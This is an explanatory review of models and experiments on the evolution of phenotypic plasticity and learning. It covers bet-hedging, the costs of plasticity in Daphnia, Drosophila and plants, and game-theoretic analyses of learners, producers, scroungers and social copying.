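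Individual differences in cues can partly replace a separate hedging mechanism. Tufto notes that if relatives develop in slightly different surroundings, plasticity itself makes them differ. When relatives' fitness is already only weakly correlated, other kinds of hedging are less necessary, a point ten Brink (2023) makes about phenotypic variation in general.

Sometimes the population itself is the shared cue. *Can You Trust Who You See?* (Lange, Travis and colleagues, 2021) simulated juveniles that could either adopt whichever of two adult forms was more common or choose at random. Copying the majority helped when selection on survival was strong and the environment changed slowly, because deaths among the worse-suited adults shifted the majority toward the better-suited form. But when plasticity carried no fitness penalty, so many juveniles came to rely on copying that the majority often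 stopped changing with the environment. A penalty kept copying rarer, and the population then matched its environment more often.

### Speed and predictability together

When the environment changes slowly, a lineage can also adapt by evolving the fixed part of its reaction norm along with the conditions. *Evolutionary tipping points in the capacity to adapt to environmental change* (Botero, Weissing and colleagues, 2015) examined when each kind of response evolves by simulating animals that needed insulation to match a temperature that rose and fell in cycles. The researchers varied the number of generations per cycle and the correlation between a cue and the temperature that followed. Each genotype could carry two reaction norms and a probability of using each. Other genes determined whether the animal used the cue and whether it could readjust after development. Developing plastically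 reduced an animal's fitness, and each later adjustment reduced it further. The researchers ran 100 populations of 5,000 animals for 50,000 generations under each set of conditions.

When cues were informative and temperatures changed quickly, the animals evolved to readjust their insulation throughout life. When temperatures changed more slowly, they evolved to adjust it once, during development, because further changes no longer brought a net benefit. When cues were poor and change was slow, average insulation gradually evolved to follow the temperature, with a lag, a process called *adaptive tracking*.

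Bet-hedging evolved when change was both fast and hard to predict. When individuals lived through the whole temperature cycle, they all evolved insulation suited to the average temperature. When a cycle lasted about three generations, so that each individual experienced only part of it, genotypes evolved that produced both heavily and lightly insulated offspring.

These strategies evolved under largely separate ranges of conditions. The researchers then moved evolved populations into new conditions for another 1,000 generations. Populations coped with quite large changes if the same kind of strategy still worked, but often died out if they needed a different one. In one example, the researchers lowered the correlation between cue and temperature from 0.3 to 0.2, a change barely visible in a plot of the cues. The plastic populations began to shrink at once, and most went extinct before the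 mutations for bet-hedging appeared. A few acquired the mutations in time and recovered.

An animal with perfect insulation and no fitness penalties left only 2.2 offspring on average, and populations in the bet-hedging region often went extinct even without a transition. Crossing a boundary raised the risk further, including for some moves into more predictable environments. Switching between lifelong and one-time adjustment was much safer because it required few genetic changes.

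Tufto argues that the abrupt boundaries may come from the model's assumptions. A single gene turned plasticity on or off at a threshold, the full cost of developing it appeared at once, and turning it off reset the slope to zero. With a quadratic cost, a very small slope has almost no cost, so the best response fades gradually as the cue gets worse. With a fixed cost, the cost of a small slope may exceed its benefit. For instance, suppose the fixed cost just cancels the benefit of plasticity when the bird's cue has a noise variance of 3. By the slope formula, the best slope falls gradually to 0.25 as the noise rises to that level, then drops to zero. Botero and colleagues reported that their regions persisted under other ways of translating genes into traits, but that does not show how sudden the transitions would be in nature.

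In Tufto's own model, slopes vary continuously and the strategies overlap. Diversifying bet-hedging evolves only if the variance of the mismatch between the average phenotype and the optimum exceeds ω<sub>*z*</sub>². If the average is close to the optimum, more variation mostly moves individuals away from the best value. When the average is usually far from the optimum, the few individuals that are near it by chance gain more than the others lose.

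Plasticity can remove the advantage of diversifying by reducing the mismatch. Suppose the optimum has a variance of 3 and ω<sub>*z*</sub>² is 1. If the cue's correlation with the optimum is ρ and plasticity itself doesn't reduce fitness, the best slope leaves a mismatch variance of 3(1 − ρ²). Selection then favors diversifying only while ρ is below about 0.82. In Tufto's results for the same variances, bet-hedging appears only when the environment's correlation with its past fades within about three generations. When the optimum's variance is 1, bet-hedging does not evolve at any speed of environmental change.

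In the model, when fluctuations are slow and selection matches typical field estimates, plasticity accounts for about 91% of adaptation and genetic change in elevation for 9%. Field results are partly consistent with this. In a study that Tufto cites, red squirrels bred earlier by 3.7 days per generation through plasticity and 0.8 days through genetic change. In birds, plasticity contributed to changes in the timing of breeding or migration in all 18 studies that tested for it. Plants fit the model less well, since plasticity and genetic change both contributed significantly in 26 of 38 studies, although 17 of the 38 compared places rather than following populations over time.

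### After a sudden shift

In the cases so far, the environment varied around a long-term average. In 2009, the evolutionary biologist Russell Lande modeled what happens when it suddenly moves far outside its usual range. In his model, average fitness drops in the first generation, while existing plasticity moves the phenotype part of the way to the new optimum. Plasticity then evolves rapidly to a higher level, bringing the phenotype close to the optimum. After that, plasticity slowly declines as genetic changes in elevation replace the plastic response.

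Suppose the best slope was 0.5 before the shift, and both the average cue and the optimum increase by 10 units. The trait of an animal with that slope increases by 5 and is still 5 short of the optimum, while a relative with a slope of 0.6 is only 4 short. The shift magnifies small differences in slope. With the genetic variances that Kuijper and Hoyle use, differences in slope contribute 0.045 × 10², or 4.5, to the trait's variance after the shift, while differences in elevation contribute 0.1. Selection therefore initially changes the trait about 45 times faster through slope than through elevation.

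However, conditions still fluctuate around the new average, and the steep slope makes the animals overreact to ordinary noise in the cue. Selection can reduce the slope without moving the average phenotype away from the optimum if the elevation rises to compensate. In this example, the slope eventually returns to 0.5 and the elevation settles 5 units above its old value.

This decline requires continuing fluctuations unless plasticity itself reduces fitness. In a constant new environment, a plastic response with no fitness penalty and a genetic change in elevation can produce the same phenotype, so selection does little to replace one with the other. Scheiner, Barfield and Holt (2017), in *The genetics of phenotypic plasticity. XV*, simulated sudden shifts between otherwise constant environments and found that fixed genetic effects took much longer to replace plasticity than an environment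 is likely to stay stable.

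## Costs and limits of plasticity

Several of the models discussed so far include a fitness penalty for plasticity, which lowers the best slope, but they don't explain where the penalty comes from or show that real organisms bear it.

Something seems to limit plasticity. A genotype that could produce the best phenotype in every environment should replace all the others, yet most species consist of individuals with a range of fixed phenotypes. *The genetics of phenotypic plasticity. X. Variation versus uncertainty* sets out to explain this paradox. *The genetics of phenotypic plasticity. XVII. Response to climate change* cites a meta-analysis (a statistical summary of earlier studies) in which about half of plant traits showed no plasticity and only about a third showed adaptive plasticity.

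### Five costs and four limits

In *Costs and limits of phenotypic plasticity* (1998), DeWitt, Sih and Wilson distinguished the costs of plasticity from its limits. Plasticity has a *cost* if a plastic genotype is less fit than a fixed genotype that produces the same trait. It has a *limit* if the plastic genotype cannot produce the best trait value.

Their list has five costs. Maintenance costs come from the sensory and regulatory machinery, which an organism has to keep running even when there is nothing to respond to. A brain, for example, uses a lot of energy. Production costs arise when making a trait plastically takes more than making the same trait by a fixed program. A *Daphnia* that has to build a helmet quickly, for instance, might use more material than one that grows it gradually from birth. Information costs are the time and energy spent finding out about the environment, and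 the opportunities missed while doing so. Bumblebees need practice before they can handle a new kind of flower well, as Mery and Kawecki (2004) mention in *An operating cost of learning in Drosophila melanogaster*.

Developmental instability is a cost if a plastic genotype's offspring vary more even when they grow up in the same environment. If the best spine length is 800 micrometers and the members of a plastic clone range from 700 to 900, most miss the optimum although their average is right. Genetic costs arise when the genes behind plasticity have harmful side effects or sit close to harmful genes. Some parts of the rice genome that affect how grain clusters respond to carbon dioxide also affect the plant's total mass, according to *Phenotypic Plasticity in Arabidopsis thaliana Is Fitness-Neutral, and Costs Are Lacking* (Shamsid-Deen and Whitney, 2026). Selection for that response could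 therefore also change the plant's size, which could help or harm the plant.

One of the four limits is unreliable information. Langerhans and DeWitt (2002) found that snails change their shells in response to all sunfish alike, including those that don't eat snails. Another is time lag. Brown algae raise their chemical defenses by about 20% after an animal grazes on them, but Schneider notes that this can take up to two weeks, by which time the grazer may have gone. A plastic genotype may also have a narrow developmental range. For example, it might grow spines of only 600 micrometers where a fixed genotype grows 800. Finally, a part added late may work less well than one built in from the start. A snail that thickens its shell only after a predator arrives might end up with a weaker shell than a snail that grew a thick one all along.

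### The standard test

The cost of plasticity is different from the cost of the trait itself, though the two are easy to confuse. *Constraints on the evolution of phenotypic plasticity* (Murren, Auld and colleagues, 2015) separates them with an example of three *Daphnia* genotypes. One always grows short head spines, one always grows long spines, and one grows long spines only when it detects predators. The fitness values below are invented for illustration.

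| Genotype | Fitness without predators | Fitness with predators |
|---|---|---|
| Always short spines (200 micrometers) | 1.00 | 0.60 |
| Always long spines (800 micrometers) | 0.60 | 1.00 |
| Plastic (200 or 800 micrometers) | 0.95 | 0.95 |

Without predators, long spines lower fitness by 0.40, which is a cost of the phenotype. The cost of plasticity is the difference in fitness between the plastic genotype and the fixed genotype with the same spines, which is 0.05. If a fraction *p* of the animals live with predators, the average fitness is 1 − 0.4*p* for the short-spined genotype, 0.6 + 0.4*p* for the long-spined one, and 0.95 for the plastic one. The plastic genotype is fitter than both when *p* is between 0.125 and 0.875, so a cost of this size prevents plasticity from spreading only where one of the environments is rare.

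To look for such a cost in real organisms, researchers usually raise many genotypes in two environments and fit a regression to their fitness in one of them:

$$W = \beta_0 + \beta_1 z + \beta_2\,pl + \text{error}$$

*W* is a genotype's average fitness in that environment and *z* is its average trait value there. Its plasticity, *pl*, can be measured as the difference between its trait values in the two environments. Because the equation includes *z*, β<sub>2</sub> in effect measures how fitness varies with plasticity among genotypes that have the same trait value. A negative β<sub>2</sub> indicates a cost of plasticity, because the more plastic genotypes are less fit. If β<sub>2</sub> is positive, the less plastic genotypes are less fit, which researchers call a cost of canalization (holding a trait steady). In the *Daphnia* example, β<sub>2</sub> is −0.05/600 per micrometer in both environments.

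In a 2009 meta-analysis, Van Buskirk and Steiner collected 536 coefficients of this kind and found that costs of plasticity were no more frequent than costs of canalization. Murren and colleagues give the count as 262 positive, 262 negative and 12 zero, as one would expect if plasticity had nothing to do with fitness. But about 20% of the results were significant in each direction, more than chance should produce. Murren and colleagues suggest that some researchers left out null results, that small samples produced false positives, and that some studies effectively counted one result several times by testing genetically correlated traits.

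Auld, Agrawal and Relyea (2010), in *Re-evaluating the costs and limits of adaptive phenotypic plasticity*, reviewed 24 studies and found that most of the detected costs were specific to one environment. This is odd if the costs come from sensory and regulatory machinery, which the organism carries everywhere. Their simulations also showed that the regression used to detect these costs can mislead when a trait and its plasticity are strongly correlated. If the genotypes with the longest spines are also the most plastic, it is hard to tell whether spine length or plasticity affects fitness.

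### Two recent plant experiments

Shamsid-Deen and Whitney tested for costs of plasticity in 21 lines of thale cress (*Arabidopsis thaliana*) from around the world. They grew 1,008 plants with and without fertilizer, a competing grass and a leaf-eating caterpillar, in all eight combinations, and analyzed the 902 that survived. The caterpillars did not affect the traits, so they left that treatment out of the later analysis. They found no cost of plasticity in any of eight traits, including height and time to flowering. The only significant plasticity coefficient was positive, meaning that lines whose leaf number responded more to fertilizer set more seed in the control environment.

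However, each regression had at most 21 data points, one per line. In one regression, seed output fell by 0.42 standard deviations for each standard deviation increase in plasticity, and even that was not statistically significant. The experiment could therefore have missed a fairly large cost. The plants also grew in good soil, which may have reduced any cost. Other researchers have found costs of plasticity in the same species, in one case under different temperatures.

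Love and Ferris (2026), in *Phenotypic plasticity is broadly adaptive across an elevation gradient*, studied the question in the field using the cutleaf monkeyflower, a small annual plant from California's Sierra Nevada. They crossed a low-elevation plant whose leaf shape barely responded to day length with a high-elevation plant whose leaves became more lobed on long days. They then inbred the descendants to make 225 lines. Crossing reshuffles the parents' genes, which breaks up many associations between plasticity and other traits. The researchers measured each line's plasticity in growth chambers and planted 4,950 plants, including some from the parent lines, in five gardens in Yosemite National Park.

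Lines whose leaves became more lobed on short days produced more seeds than nonplastic lines in both the low and the high gardens, contrary to the expectation that selection would act against plasticity at low elevation. Lines with the opposite response clearly produced more seeds than nonplastic lines only in the high gardens. The low-elevation result rests on a small sample, because few plants there survived long enough to set seed.

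The monkeyflower result reflects the net effect of plasticity, not its cost alone. Love and Ferris couldn't measure leaf shape consistently in the field without damaging the plants, so their regression did not include the shape of the leaves each plant grew there. If the plastic lines grew leaves that suited the site better, the coefficient for plasticity includes that benefit along with any cost.

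### How a regression can miss a cost

A regression that includes the trait can still mix the costs of plasticity with benefits. De Lisle and Rowe (2023), in *Condition dependence and the paradox of missing plasticity costs*, argue that this happens because individuals vary in *condition*, the total resources available to them. A genotype that is good at finding food can be more plastic than a poor forager and still leave more offspring, which hides the cost of plasticity. Similarly, people with large houses often have expensive cars too, even though money spent on a house can't be spent on a car.

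Suppose that plasticity, *b*, rises in step with condition, *R*, so that *b* = *R* in suitable units. Let β<sub>*R*</sub> be the effect of condition on fitness and *C* the effect of plasticity, which is negative if plasticity is costly. Then

$$W = \mu + \beta_R R + \beta_1 z + C b = \mu + \beta_1 z + (\beta_R + C)\,b$$

A researcher who can't measure condition will estimate β<sub>*R*</sub> + *C* instead of *C*. For example, if a unit of plasticity lowers fitness by 0.2 and a unit of condition raises it by 0.5, the estimate is +0.3, and the researcher will report a cost of canalization. The estimate is negative only if the cost of plasticity is larger than the benefit of good condition, which De Lisle and Rowe consider unlikely.

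In De Lisle and Rowe's other model, resources affect the trait itself, so a genotype's trait may differ between two environments partly because it gets more food in one of them. This part of its plasticity has no cost, but it makes the costly part harder to detect. They suggest that condition could also explain why researchers find costs more often in stressful environments. They explain how a real cost could go undetected, but the regressions would look much the same if there were no cost.

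### Selecting for learning

Another approach is to select populations for greater plasticity and see what else changes. If replicate populations start from the same stock and those selected for plasticity all get worse at something, the selection probably caused the decline.

Mery and Kawecki bred flies to remember which fruit jelly had been bitter. In *A fitness cost of learning ability in Drosophila melanogaster* (2003), they tested how well larvae from these selected populations and from control populations competed for food. The two groups competed equally well with 125 milligrams of yeast, but larvae from the selected populations did worse with 50 or 25 milligrams. Inbreeding can also weaken small laboratory populations, so the researchers crossed populations within each group. Crossing did not change the larvae's competitive ability, which rules out unequal inbreeding as the explanation.

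The larvae did not have to remember any bitter jelly, so this cost came with the ability to learn, whether or not a fly used it. It also affected a different stage of life from the benefit, since only adults choose where to lay eggs. An experiment that gave the larvae plenty of food would have missed the cost.

Mery and Kawecki then looked for a cost of using the ability to learn. After 57 generations of selection, they divided flies from each of five selected lines and five control lines into two groups. Every day for 24 days, one group had to avoid a dish made bitter with quinine, which was pineapple one day and orange the next. The other group had the same dishes without quinine. Both groups were short of food because they spent each night with only plain agar and a little yeast.

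From about the twelfth day, flies in the selected lines that had to keep learning laid fewer and fewer eggs compared with those that did not. The control lines, which showed no detectable learning, laid as many eggs with the quinine as without it, so quinine alone does not explain the drop. Survival was the same in all groups. Without the daily task, the selected lines laid as many eggs as the control lines, so in adults the cost appeared only when the flies had to learn.

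The selected lines varied widely around the average. When the researchers analyzed the five lines separately, only two showed a clear decline in egg-laying. The lines that were still learning well at the end tended to show the largest drops in egg-laying, with a correlation of −0.93 over the last six days, and no line maintained both learning and egg-laying. With only five lines, though, that correlation could easily be an overestimate.

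The cause is also uncertain. Learning may use energy that would otherwise go into eggs. Alternatively, so many reversals may have confused the flies' memories, so that they avoided both fruits and laid fewer eggs. But if that were the whole explanation, the lines that learned worst by the end should also have laid the fewest eggs, and the opposite happened.

Selection experiments don't always show a cost of plasticity. In *Evolution of thermal tolerance and phenotypic plasticity*, populations of a single-celled marine alga evolved under rapidly fluctuating temperatures and became 1.5 to 2.9 times as plastic as their ancestor. These populations did not grow markedly more slowly when moved to stable temperatures, although they should have if plasticity itself were costly.

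Murren and colleagues expect costs of plasticity to be negligible in most organisms, but think learning is a likely exception. A learner has to try several behaviors, most of them wrong, and needs a nervous system to process the results, while a simple switch needs much less. In one comparison of more than 900 *Daphnia* genes, salt-tolerant plastic genotypes did not make more gene transcripts or longer proteins, or use more energy making them, than specialists with a narrow tolerance.

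Selection can also reduce a cost over time. An ancestor of baker's yeast had a single gene whose protein both detected the sugar galactose and helped digest it, so the cell kept making some of the protein even when there was no galactose. The gene was later duplicated, and one copy specialized in detection and the other in digestion. Cells can now leave the digestion gene largely off until they need it. Murren and colleagues class the ancestor's production of the protein in the absence of galactose as a cost of phenotype.

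### Losing plasticity without a cost

An organism can lose an unused ability even if keeping it is free, because mutations damage the genes behind it and selection does not remove them. If a fraction *u* of working copies breaks in each generation, the share still working after *t* generations is about

$$(1-u)^t$$

If mutations disable an unused ability at a rate *u* of 0.001 per generation, about 37% of copies still work after 1,000 generations and less than 1% after 5,000. Mutation generally matters more than selection against the unused ability when *u* is greater than the fraction by which the ability reduces fitness.

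Murren and colleagues describe a test of this in the bacterium *Bacillus subtilis*, which can form tough spores when food runs low. Maughan and colleagues kept five populations for 6,000 generations in conditions that did not select for spores, and all five lost the ability to form them. They used the measured mutation rate to calculate how long the loss should take if the ability had no cost. Four populations showed no detectable cost. In the fifth, selection seemed to have sped up the loss, but the damaging mutation may have spread only because it occurred alongside a beneficial one elsewhere in the genome.

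Sometimes an ability that seems lost is only switched off. Larvae of many parasitic wasps develop on a single host insect and take over its fat, and biologists had concluded that the wasps' common ancestor lost the ability to make fat more than 200 million years ago. Several species seemed to have regained it later. Visser, Alborn and colleagues (*Phenotypic plasticity explains apparent reverse evolution of fat synthesis in parasitic wasps*, 2021) raised daughters of the same mothers on either lean or fat species of fruit fly. In general, the wasps that grew up on lean hosts made fat, and those that grew up on fat hosts did not. Earlier tests had used only one host species, so they could not reveal the switch.

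This raised the question of how a rarely used switch could survive. The researchers simulated wasps that make fat if

$$w_F F + w_N N > T$$

where *F* is the fat available from the host and *N* is the supply of sugars and other nutrients. A wasp inherits the two weights and the threshold *T*, and each of the three has a 0.001 chance of mutating in every generation. The researchers let switches evolve in a variable environment until they worked perfectly. They then moved populations of 10,000 to an environment where hosts were always fat, and followed them for a million generations. Making fat at the wrong time lowered a wasp's fitness, but having a working switch did not.

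The switch soon decayed in populations that never needed it again. In tests under the old variable conditions, it was correct only 50% of the time, no better than never making fat. When the variable conditions returned about once every 100 generations, the switch's accuracy dropped at first but eventually exceeded 90%. When they returned about once every 1,000 generations, its accuracy recovered to more than 75%.

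The surviving switches had become less vulnerable to mutation. In this model, doubling both weights and the threshold leaves every decision unchanged. Mutations stay the same size, however, so they have less effect on a switch with larger values. This protection evolved slowly. Even with a return every 100 generations, accuracy took about 100,000 generations to climb back above 90%.

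## Learners among other agents: when the environment is the population

In the models so far, the best action depended on things like the weather or the food supply, and it stayed best no matter how many animals chose it. When animals compete or cooperate, the best action also depends on what the others do. An evolving population is therefore a changing environment, and it might favor learners as a changeable food supply can.

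### A learner in the Hawk-Dove game

In the earlier Hawk-Dove game, the prize is worth 2 and an injury subtracts 4. If a fraction *h* of the animals are Hawks, a Hawk averages 2 − 3*h* and a Dove averages 1 − *h*. At equilibrium, half the animals are Hawks and both types average 0.5.

Suppose a learner meets a new partner every time, finds out which action has the higher average payoff, and gives up 0.1 of its payoff for the ability to learn. If only 20% of the animals are Hawks, Hawks average 1.4, Doves 0.8 and the whole population 0.92. The learner plays hawk and earns 1.3, which is above average, so learners become more common, although Hawks increase faster. The payoff from playing hawk falls as Hawks spread, and once about 41% of the animals are Hawks, a rare learner earns less than the average. When half are Hawks, both actions earn 0.5 but the learner earns only 0.4, so selection eliminates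 learners.

The outcome is different if the learner plays many rounds with each partner and adapts to that partner. In the half-Hawk population, it plays dove against Hawks and gets 0, and plays hawk against Doves and gets 2, so it averages 0.9 after a deduction of 0.1 for learning. Learners spread, and the Doves die out. When two learners meet, one ends up playing hawk and the other dove, for an average of 1 before the deduction. The population settles at 55% Hawks and 45% learners, and both earn 0.35, which is less than the animals earned before any of them could learn.

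### Why fixed strategies usually win

Smead and Zollman (2009), in *The Stability of Strategic Plasticity*, study games in general and conclude that frequency dependence alone is unlikely to maintain plasticity that carries a fitness penalty. They assume that animals pair up at random and play many rounds with the same partner, and that the game never changes. A learner can't see its partner's type and has to infer it from the partner's play. Against a partner with a fixed strategy, the learner ends up playing the best response. Two learners settle into a Nash equilibrium, a pair of strategies in which neither player could gain by changing alone. The pairs play for long enough that early mistakes don't matter. The penalty for learning is fixed and smaller than any difference between payoffs in the game.

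In most games, a fixed strategy can invade a population of only learners. Because a learner adapts to a fixed partner, the fixed partner in effect chooses the outcome. The fixed strategy that does best against a partner who responds optimally earns at least as much among learners as the better-off player in any equilibrium between fixed actions. Learners playing each other can't average more than that, and learning also reduces their payoff. In the Hawk-Dove example, a Hawk gets 2 from every learner, while learners get 0.9 from each other. Smead and Zollman found exceptions only in larger games, such as a modified rock-paper-scissors, and only when learners whose own options were equally good picked the action that hurt their partner most.

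Learners might still survive alongside fixed strategies, depending on the game. Symmetric games with two actions fall into three classes. In one class, which includes the Prisoner's Dilemma, one action is best whatever the partner does. In the Prisoner's Dilemma that action is defecting, so a learner ends up defecting too, but it loses fitness by having to learn what a fixed defector inherits.

In coordination games, both players gain by choosing the same action. Suppose a match is worth 1 to each player, a mismatch is worth nothing, and half the animals always choose A while the rest always choose B. Each earns 0.5 on average. A learner matches every partner but loses 0.1 to learning, so it earns 0.9 and learners spread. As they do, fixed players also earn more, because they fail to match only when they meet the opposite fixed type. Once fewer than 10% of the animals are B players, A players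 earn more than learners, and eventually only A players remain. Smead and Zollman prove that no stable mixture can contain both learners and a strategy that is the best response to itself.

Of the three classes of games, learners can last only in those like Hawk-Dove, where neither action is the best response to itself. In all three classes, learning does better than average from most starting points, so it often spreads before it declines, much as plasticity can under other kinds of stable selection.

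The argument depends on whom a learner's experiments hurt. If they hurt fixed partners more than they hurt other learners, a population of learners can be stable. Smead and Zollman think someone would have to show that this is common. When they replaced the fixed penalty for learning with occasional wrong moves, learners resisted invasion only in a narrow class of coordination games. In one example with a 10% error rate, learners get about 1.81 from each other and the best fixed strategy gets 1.80. They conclude that lasting selection for learning requires change from outside the population, such as payoffs that vary over time.

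### Producers and scroungers

Learners can be exploited in small groups as well as in pairs. In *The evolutionary consequences of learning under competition*, McNamara, Dall and colleagues (2024) imagine five animals that repeatedly choose between two actions. Each earns one point for every other animal that chose the opposite action. If all five choose at random, they average 2 points. Suppose instead that four are learners and the fifth always takes the second action. The learners adjust until both actions earn them the same average score, which happens when they take the second action a third of the time. They still average 2 points, but the fifth animal averages 8/3 points.

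McNamara and colleagues then simulated groups of ten in which every animal learned but could inherit a bias toward one action. One game, producer-scrounger, models flocks in which some birds search for food and others wait to share what the searchers find. In each round, each producer has a 63% chance of finding food. If it does, it eats 2 units and splits the other 3 equally between itself and all the scroungers. A lone scrounger among nine producers averages 8.5 units a round, while each producer averages 2.2. When nine birds scrounge and one produces, each scrounger averages 0.19 units and the producer 1.45.

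In the model, populations that reproduced asexually split into inherited types. Under one learning rule, the types were birds biased toward producing, birds biased toward scrounging, and relatively unbiased birds that responded quickly to what they learned. Flexible learners persisted among near-specialists, though in this model learning carried no fitness penalty. A bias gives less advantage in larger groups, because each animal has less influence on the others.

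*Evolution of learned strategy choice in a frequency-dependent game* (Katsnelson, Motro and colleagues, 2012) simulated inherited and learned choices between producing and scrounging. Learning spread to every individual when the environment fluctuated enough and when the players were unequal, although an earlier analysis had suggested that once some individuals learn, the rest have no reason to. Inequality mattered most where the environment was stable or changed only mildly. Without enough change or inequality, inherited choices were likely to take over.

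A bird that is as able as its flockmates has little to learn at equilibrium, because both roles yield the same amount of food, and away from equilibrium the better role changes as others switch. A bird whose abilities differ from its flockmates' can learn which role suits it, and that is more stable. Suppose each bird gains one food item a day by playing the role that suits it, but doesn't inherit that role along with its abilities. With two equally common kinds of bird, a fixed player is in the wrong role half the time and loses half an item a day on average. Learning is worthwhile if it uses up less food than that. In the two-action model, such differences lower *f*, the chance that an inherited choice is right, even if the outside world never changes. Smead and Zollman's players differed only in their strategies, so their argument does not cover this case.

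Real birds do learn which role to play. In *Learning behaviorally stable solutions to producer–scrounger games* (Morand-Ferron and Giraldeau, 2010), birds trained under one set of conditions scrounged more than birds trained under another, and the difference persisted when both groups faced the same conditions, which a fixed rule alone can't explain. But individuals can also be very consistent. In *Stable producer–scrounger dynamics in wild birds* (Aplin and Morand-Ferron, 2017), five subpopulations of great tits divided into producers and scroungers within four weeks, and individuals kept their roles over three years. Slower learners were more likely to scrounge. A link between foraging role and learning ability also evolved in a simulation in *Co-evolution of learning complexity and social foraging strategies* (Arbilly, Motro and colleagues), which suggests one way that good and poor learners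 could coexist.

### Too many situations to inherit

Other animals also make the environment more complicated. An animal at a feeding site may face competitors, predators and several kinds of food, each requiring a different response. *Environmental complexity favors the evolution of learning* (Dridi and Lehmann, 2015) shows that this complexity can favor learning even if the right responses never change between generations. The learner's rival in the model is an animal with innate conditional responses rather than a single fixed action, and the model is not a game.

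The animal has *m* memory slots, and each holds either an innate response or a learned one that it can later forget and replace. It encounters *N<sub>s</sub>* kinds of stimulus over its life, but only a block of *N<sub>b</sub>* at a time. At each step, there is a probability *γ* that a new block replaces the current one. An innate response is always right and pays π<sub>*C*</sub>, a learned one pays π<sub>*L*</sub>, and a guess pays π<sub>*U*</sub>. Starting from a population with only innate responses, selection favors giving one slot to learning if

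$$\left(\frac{1-\gamma}{N_b} + \frac{\gamma}{N_s}\right)(N_s - m + 1)(\pi_L - \pi_U) > \pi_C - \pi_U$$

The first bracket is the chance of meeting the same stimulus twice in a row, which is all a single slot can use. The second is the number of stimuli for which the animal has no innate response. As an example, an animal has 20 slots and meets blocks of 10 stimuli that change with probability 0.1. An innate response pays 10, a learned one 5.5 and a guess 1. If there are 40 stimuli in total, the left side is 8.7 and the right side is 9, so learning fails. With 400 stimuli, the left side is about 155.

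In the two-action model, learning could never be an advantage when *f* was 1. It is an advantage here because the animal can't store every correct response, so a slot it can reuse helps more than one more innate response. The result therefore depends on innate and learned responses competing for the same limited capacity. The animal also has to meet the same stimuli repeatedly over short periods, or it will forget learned responses before it can use them.

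### When more information is a handicap

In *A model for the evolution of reinforcement learning in fluctuating games*, Dridi and Lehmann (2015) found that simple trial-and-error learners can beat learners that use more information, even when the extra information is free. The payoffs in their model fluctuate between several games, and the animals can't tell which game they are playing, so in the long run they respond to the average payoffs.

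In one version of the model, an animal updates its tendency *M* to take an action *a* after each round *t*:

$$M_{t+1}(a) = \frac{t\,M_t(a) + w\,\pi(a)}{t+1}$$

Here π(*a*) is the payoff that action *a* produced, or would have produced, given what the partner just did. The weight *w* is 1 for the action the animal took. For the other action, *w* is 0 in a trial-and-error learner and 1 in a better-informed learner, which can work out the payoff that action would have produced.

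Suppose the average game is a Prisoner's Dilemma in which two cooperators get 2 each and two defectors get 0. If only one defects, it gets 5 and the cooperator loses 3. After a round of mutual cooperation, a trial-and-error learner credits cooperation with 2 and defection with nothing, so it tends to cooperate again. A better-informed learner credits defection with the 5 it would have got and moves toward defecting. If the partner defects, the better-informed learner compares 0 for defecting with −3 for cooperating and again favors defecting.

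Pairs of better-informed learners therefore end up with 0 each. Trial-and-error learners that start out inclined enough to cooperate settle on cooperating with each other and get 2 each. When the two types meet, the trial-and-error learner soon learns to defect because it loses 3 by cooperating, so the better-informed learner can't exploit it in the long run. As long as animals keep one partner for life, trial-and-error learners do better on average and take over.

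Trial-and-error learners don't keep this advantage if lives are short and animals respond weakly to payoffs, because they lose too much before they learn to defect. If both types start out inclined to defect, the outcome can depend on which is more common at first. When animals changed partners every round, the better-informed learners usually won. Trial-and-error learners ended up at 20% of the population or less in nine of the ten conditions that Dridi and Lehmann simulated, and at about half in the tenth.

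Smead and Zollman's result for the Prisoner's Dilemma does not apply to these cooperating pairs, because it assumes that two learners reach a Nash equilibrium, which here means that both defect. But Dridi and Lehmann included no fixed strategies. A fixed cooperator could get the same payoff of 2 from cooperative trial-and-error learners without losing any of it to learning. If fixed cooperators spread, defectors could exploit them, so the model doesn't show that learning would last against every competing strategy.

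### Copying what others have learned

An animal can also avoid the effort of learning for itself by copying another animal. In 1988, the anthropologist Alan Rogers showed that this need not make a population any fitter, a result known as Rogers' paradox. Laland (2004) explains why. When copiers are rare, most of the animals they copy have tested the environment for themselves, so copiers get accurate information without doing the testing. As copiers become more common, they increasingly copy each other, and their information gets worse. The population reaches equilibrium when copiers and individual learners do equally well.

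For example, let the right behavior be worth 1 and the wrong one 0. Individual learners always find the right behavior but pay 0.2, so they earn 0.8. Copiers pay nothing and imitate a random member of the previous generation. In each generation, there is a 10% chance that the environment changes and makes all the old behavior wrong. If a fraction *L* of the population learns individually, the long-run share of copiers with the right behavior is

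$$q = \frac{0.9L}{0.1 + 0.9L}$$

A lone copier is right 90% of the time and earns 0.9. When 30% of the animals are copiers, copiers earn 0.86 and the population averages 0.82. Copiers still earn more than learners, so copying spreads until about 56% of the animals are copiers. Everyone then earns 0.8, the same as before any of them copied.

The paradox depends on copiers imitating at random and keeping whatever they get. Kendal, Coolen and Laland conclude that animals must copy selectively for copying to be adaptive. In 2007, Enquist and colleagues described one such strategy, *critical social learning*, in which an animal copies first and learns for itself only if the copied behavior proves unsatisfactory. They found that it outcompetes both pure copying and pure individual learning.

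If every animal in the example does this, all of them get the right behavior, and each has to learn for itself only when the environment has just changed. They average 1 − 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.98. A pure copier among them averages 0.9 and a pure individual learner 0.8, so neither can invade. But this assumes that an animal can tell whether a copied behavior works without losing anything by checking. If checking lowers its average by more than 0.08, pure copiers do better and can spread again.

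### Learning what others want

An animal can also watch others to learn what they prefer, and use this to predict what they will do in a new situation. Robalino and Robson (2016), in *The Evolution of Strategic Sophistication*, argue that this ability is most useful when games keep changing. For example, when two groups of vervet monkeys fight, a monkey on the losing side sometimes gives the alarm call for a leopard, and everyone runs. The monkey may have found by accident that the call helps in a losing fight. But if it understands that the others fear leopards, it can also use that knowledge in new situations.

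In the simplest version of the model, one player chooses left or right, and a second player then chooses between two outcomes. Suppose left offers the first player's best and worst outcomes, and right offers the two in between. Left is the correct choice only if the second player prefers the first player's best outcome. Without knowing the second player's preferences, the first player can do no better than chance.

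A naive learner in this model treats every new combination of outcomes as a new game, while a sophisticated learner remembers which of two outcomes other players chose. With 20 possible outcomes and four places in each game to fill, there are 160,000 possible games but only 190 pairs of outcomes to learn about. As the game acquires new outcomes, a naive learner can keep encountering unfamiliar games long after a sophisticated one has learned nearly all the relevant preferences.

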